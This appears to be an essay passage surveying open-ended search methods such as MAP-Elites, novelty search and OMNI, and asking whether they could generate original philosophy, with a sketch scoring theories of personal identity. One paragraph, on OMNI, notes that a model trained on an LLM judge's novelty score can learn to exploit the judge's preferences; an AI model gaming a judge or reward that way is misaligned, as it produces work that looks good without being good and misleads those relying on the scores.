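*Minimal Criterion Coevolution* (2017) describes a method that needs no behaviour description or archive. The mazes and robots evolve together, and the mazes become more complex. A single run produced a wide range of mazes and successful routes. The exchange of definitions and counterexamples after Gettier was similar, since a case was useful if it defeated a definition that had survived earlier cases. The comparison is loose, because a robot either gets through a maze or doesn't, while philosophers still disagree about the barn case.

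### The best of each kind

Another repair is to reward quality as well, but only in comparison with similar candidates. Researchers call this quality diversity. The best-known method is MAP-Elites, which Mouret and Clune (2015), in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, set out in detail. The user chooses a measure of performance, such as a robot's speed, and some features that should vary, such as its height and weight. The algorithm divides the possible combinations of features into cells and then works as follows:

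1. Generate some random robots and put each in the cell that matches its height and weight. If several belong in the same cell, keep the fastest.
2. Pick an occupied cell at random and make an altered copy of its robot.
3. Measure the copy's speed, height and weight.
4. Put the copy in its cell if the cell is empty or if the copy is faster than the robot already there. Otherwise discard it.
5. Return to step 2.

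Suppose the fastest short, heavy robot so far moves at 2 kilometres an hour and a tall, light one at 9. A new short, heavy robot that moves at 3 replaces the one that moves at 2 in its cell, although it is far slower than the tall one. The new robot's descendants may later become tall and light, so a slow design can lead to a fast one.

MAP-Elites also limits trivial variants. A hundred robots that differ by a gram normally compete for one place, whereas counting distinct designs would reward all of them. This works only if the user chooses sensible features. If paint colour were one of them, the map would keep the same robot in every colour.

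Mouret and Clune report that MAP-Elites often found a better overall solution than methods that looked only for the best one, but they call their data preliminary. They also say that novelty search alone does not work well in very large behaviour spaces, which is one reason researchers combine novelty with performance.

### Asking a language model what is interesting

Novelty search and MAP-Elites both require a person to decide in advance which differences count. Zhang, Lehman and colleagues (2023) gave part of that job to a language model in *OMNI*. They argue that simple measures of novelty run into Goodhart's law, because an agent can produce endless solutions that differ only superficially. A language model was trained on a great deal of writing about what people find interesting or boring, so it may recognise superficial differences without a formula.

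They tested the idea on an agent learning tasks in Crafter, a simplified two-dimensional version of Minecraft. The game had 15 tasks they considered interesting. They added 90 boring ones, such as collecting two, three or four pieces of wood, and 1,023 that were extremely hard. A standard method favours tasks on which the agent's success rate is changing, since it is learning those. This filters out impossible tasks, but not boring ones.

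OMNI prompts GPT-3 with a list of the tasks the agent already does well to pick which other tasks people would find interesting to learn next. It then multiplies the chance of choosing each task labelled boring by 0.001. Without this filter, an agent that could learn all 15 interesting and 90 boring tasks equally well would spend 86 per cent of its time on boring ones. A perfect filter would reduce that to about 0.6 per cent.

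In Crafter and two other simulated environments, agents trained with OMNI did better than agents that chose tasks at random or only by how fast they were learning. The boring tasks in Crafter, such as "collect seven wood", were easy to recognise because they repeated other tasks with a different number. A language model that recognises these may still miss a trivial variant of a theory of consciousness.

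More importantly, the language model only selected what the agent should practise. The agent earned its reward when the game registered that it had completed a task, so nothing in the system was learning to exploit the language model's preferences. When an LLM judge's novelty score is itself the reward, the model being trained can learn to exploit the judge's preferences.

*OMNI-EPIC* (2024) extends the method to tasks that a language model writes as code. Before accepting a new task, the system finds the most similar tasks in its archive and uses the language model to check whether the new one is interestingly different. This resembles a search for prior work, and it can fail in the same way if the search misses the most similar task.

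Later systems have applied related ideas to programs. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, uses language models to rewrite programs and stores the results in a database partly inspired by MAP-Elites. The Darwin Gödel Machine, also from 2025, keeps an archive of coding agents that modify their own code, and creates new agents from some that are not the current best. Both systems extend the success of archives to harder problems, but they still need to test each candidate by running it and measuring the result.

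### Does philosophy meet the conditions?

Novelty search worked in the mazes because the simulator showed what each robot did, the walls limited how the robots could differ, and the program could detect when a robot had solved the maze. None of the experiments involved philosophy, so applying their results to it is an inference.

Anyone can see where a robot ends up without interpreting its network. An essay's behaviour is harder to observe. The closest equivalent is what its thesis implies about particular cases, together with the essay's reasons. Some theories are precise enough for anyone to work out what they imply. If consciousness requires 0.3 seconds of shared information, a click that lasts 0.25 seconds isn't consciously heard. But if survival requires someone to "continue your story from the inside", a reader has to decide what that means, and an author can change the answer when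 a case becomes awkward.

Fixing a list of cases limits how theories can differ, much as walls limit movement in a maze. But a fixed list can exclude the best work, because a philosopher's contribution may be a new case, whereas solving a maze doesn't require a new location. Anyone who had listed cases about knowledge in 1962 would probably have left out the kind that made Gettier famous. He also offered no theory of his own, so his paper would have had no verdicts to record.

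Philosophy differs most from the mazes in how hard it is to recognise a solution. In the hard maze, novelty search tried about 35,000 robots on average before one reached the goal. Nearly all of them failed, but this did no harm because the program could check each one automatically. A philosopher who spent half an hour on each of 35,000 essays would need almost nine working years. An LLM judge could read them much faster, but if only one essay contained a real discovery and the judge wrongly accepted one in a thousand of the others, the discovery would be hidden among about 35 false ones.

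A person could guide the search instead of checking every result. Woolley and Stanley had a user pick interesting robots from a screen and then let the computer breed from them, search for novel descendants, or optimise for the goal. This solved the deceptive mazes with between a quarter and a third as many robots as novelty search alone. A philosopher could similarly choose which drafts a model should develop. But while a person may be able to see from a robot's path that it is heading somewhere useful, it is less obvious which strange thesis will lead to a good one.

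### A sketch for theories of personal identity

A behaviour description for theories of personal identity could record each theory's verdicts on standard cases and its reasons for them. The distance between two theories is then their average score over the cases, where a case scores 1 if the verdicts differ, 0.5 if only the reasons differ, and 0 if neither differs.

The table compares four theories with Locke's on teleportation, fission and total amnesia. The last theory holds that nobody survives anything, not even a night's sleep.

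| Theory | Teleportation | Fission | Total amnesia | Distance from Locke |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authorship theory | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Promise theory | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Animalism | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.83 |
| Nobody survives | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.67 |

The authorship theory gets 0 because its new vocabulary changes no verdicts or reasons. But the judge still has to recognise that the reasons are the same. A judge who mistakes "the author resumes her story" for a new reason in every case would give the theory 0.5, the same score as the promise theory, which is different. Banning the disputed terms before comparing reasons would help to prevent this error.

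Novelty search would need two changes to measure originality. Its archive holds only what the search itself has found, so Locke's theory would count as new the first time a model wrote it. The archive would have to start with earlier philosophy. The score should also count only the nearest neighbour, rather than an average over several, because one predecessor is enough to make a thesis unoriginal. If the archive contains Locke's theory, the promise theory and animalism, averaging with k = 3 gives the authorship theory a score of (0 + 0.5 + 0.83) / 3, or about 0.44, even though it is a copy.

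The claim that nobody survives anything scores higher than the promise theory, so without a minimal criterion, a contrarian author would do well. The criterion could require that the conclusion follows from the premises, that the essay answers the most obvious objection, and that the theory gets ordinary cases right, such as that a person survives a night's sleep. The last requirement would also exclude serious philosophers who deny that lasting selves exist, including many Buddhists. It should therefore accept an essay that explains why the ordinary judgment is mistaken, although a language model can write a plausible explanation for almost anything.

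A pass-or-fail test is harder to exploit than a score in one respect, because an essay gains nothing by passing by a wider margin. But the search will still favour bad essays that pass if they are stranger than the good ones. Suppose 10 of 1,000 bad essays pass, along with 50 good ones. If those 10 have the most unusual verdicts, the search will choose them first as parents of the next generation.

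MAP-Elites might suit philosophy better. Three cases with two possible verdicts on each give eight cells, and a system could keep the best-argued essay in each. An essay on the authorship theory would share a cell with the best defence of Locke, and would replace it only if it were better argued, not because it sounded different. Philosophers would get the strongest available argument for several positions, which is useful even if none of the positions is new. The judge would still overrate some of the essays it kept.

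### Where a computer could check

Formal parts of philosophy come closer to meeting the conditions. Population ethics, for example, includes theories that rank possible populations by a formula. Suppose one population has 10 people with a wellbeing of 10 each, and another has 1,000 people with a wellbeing of 1 each. A theory that ranks populations by total wellbeing puts the larger one first (1,000 to 100), while a theory that ranks them by average wellbeing puts the smaller one first (10 to 1). A computer could apply any such formula to thousands of pairs of populations without interpreting an essay.

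Renaming a formula would not be rewarded here. A formula that doubles the total ranks every pair of populations exactly as the total does, so the two would have the same behaviour. The minimal criterion could be that when two populations contain the same people and everyone is better off in one, the formula must rank that one higher. A solution would be a formula that meets conditions philosophers had listed beforehand, and the computer could at least test candidates for violations.

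There might be no formula for the search to find, since Gustaf Arrhenius has proved that no theory can satisfy certain combinations of plausible conditions. If the search did find one, philosophers would still have to argue about whether the conditions were the right ones.
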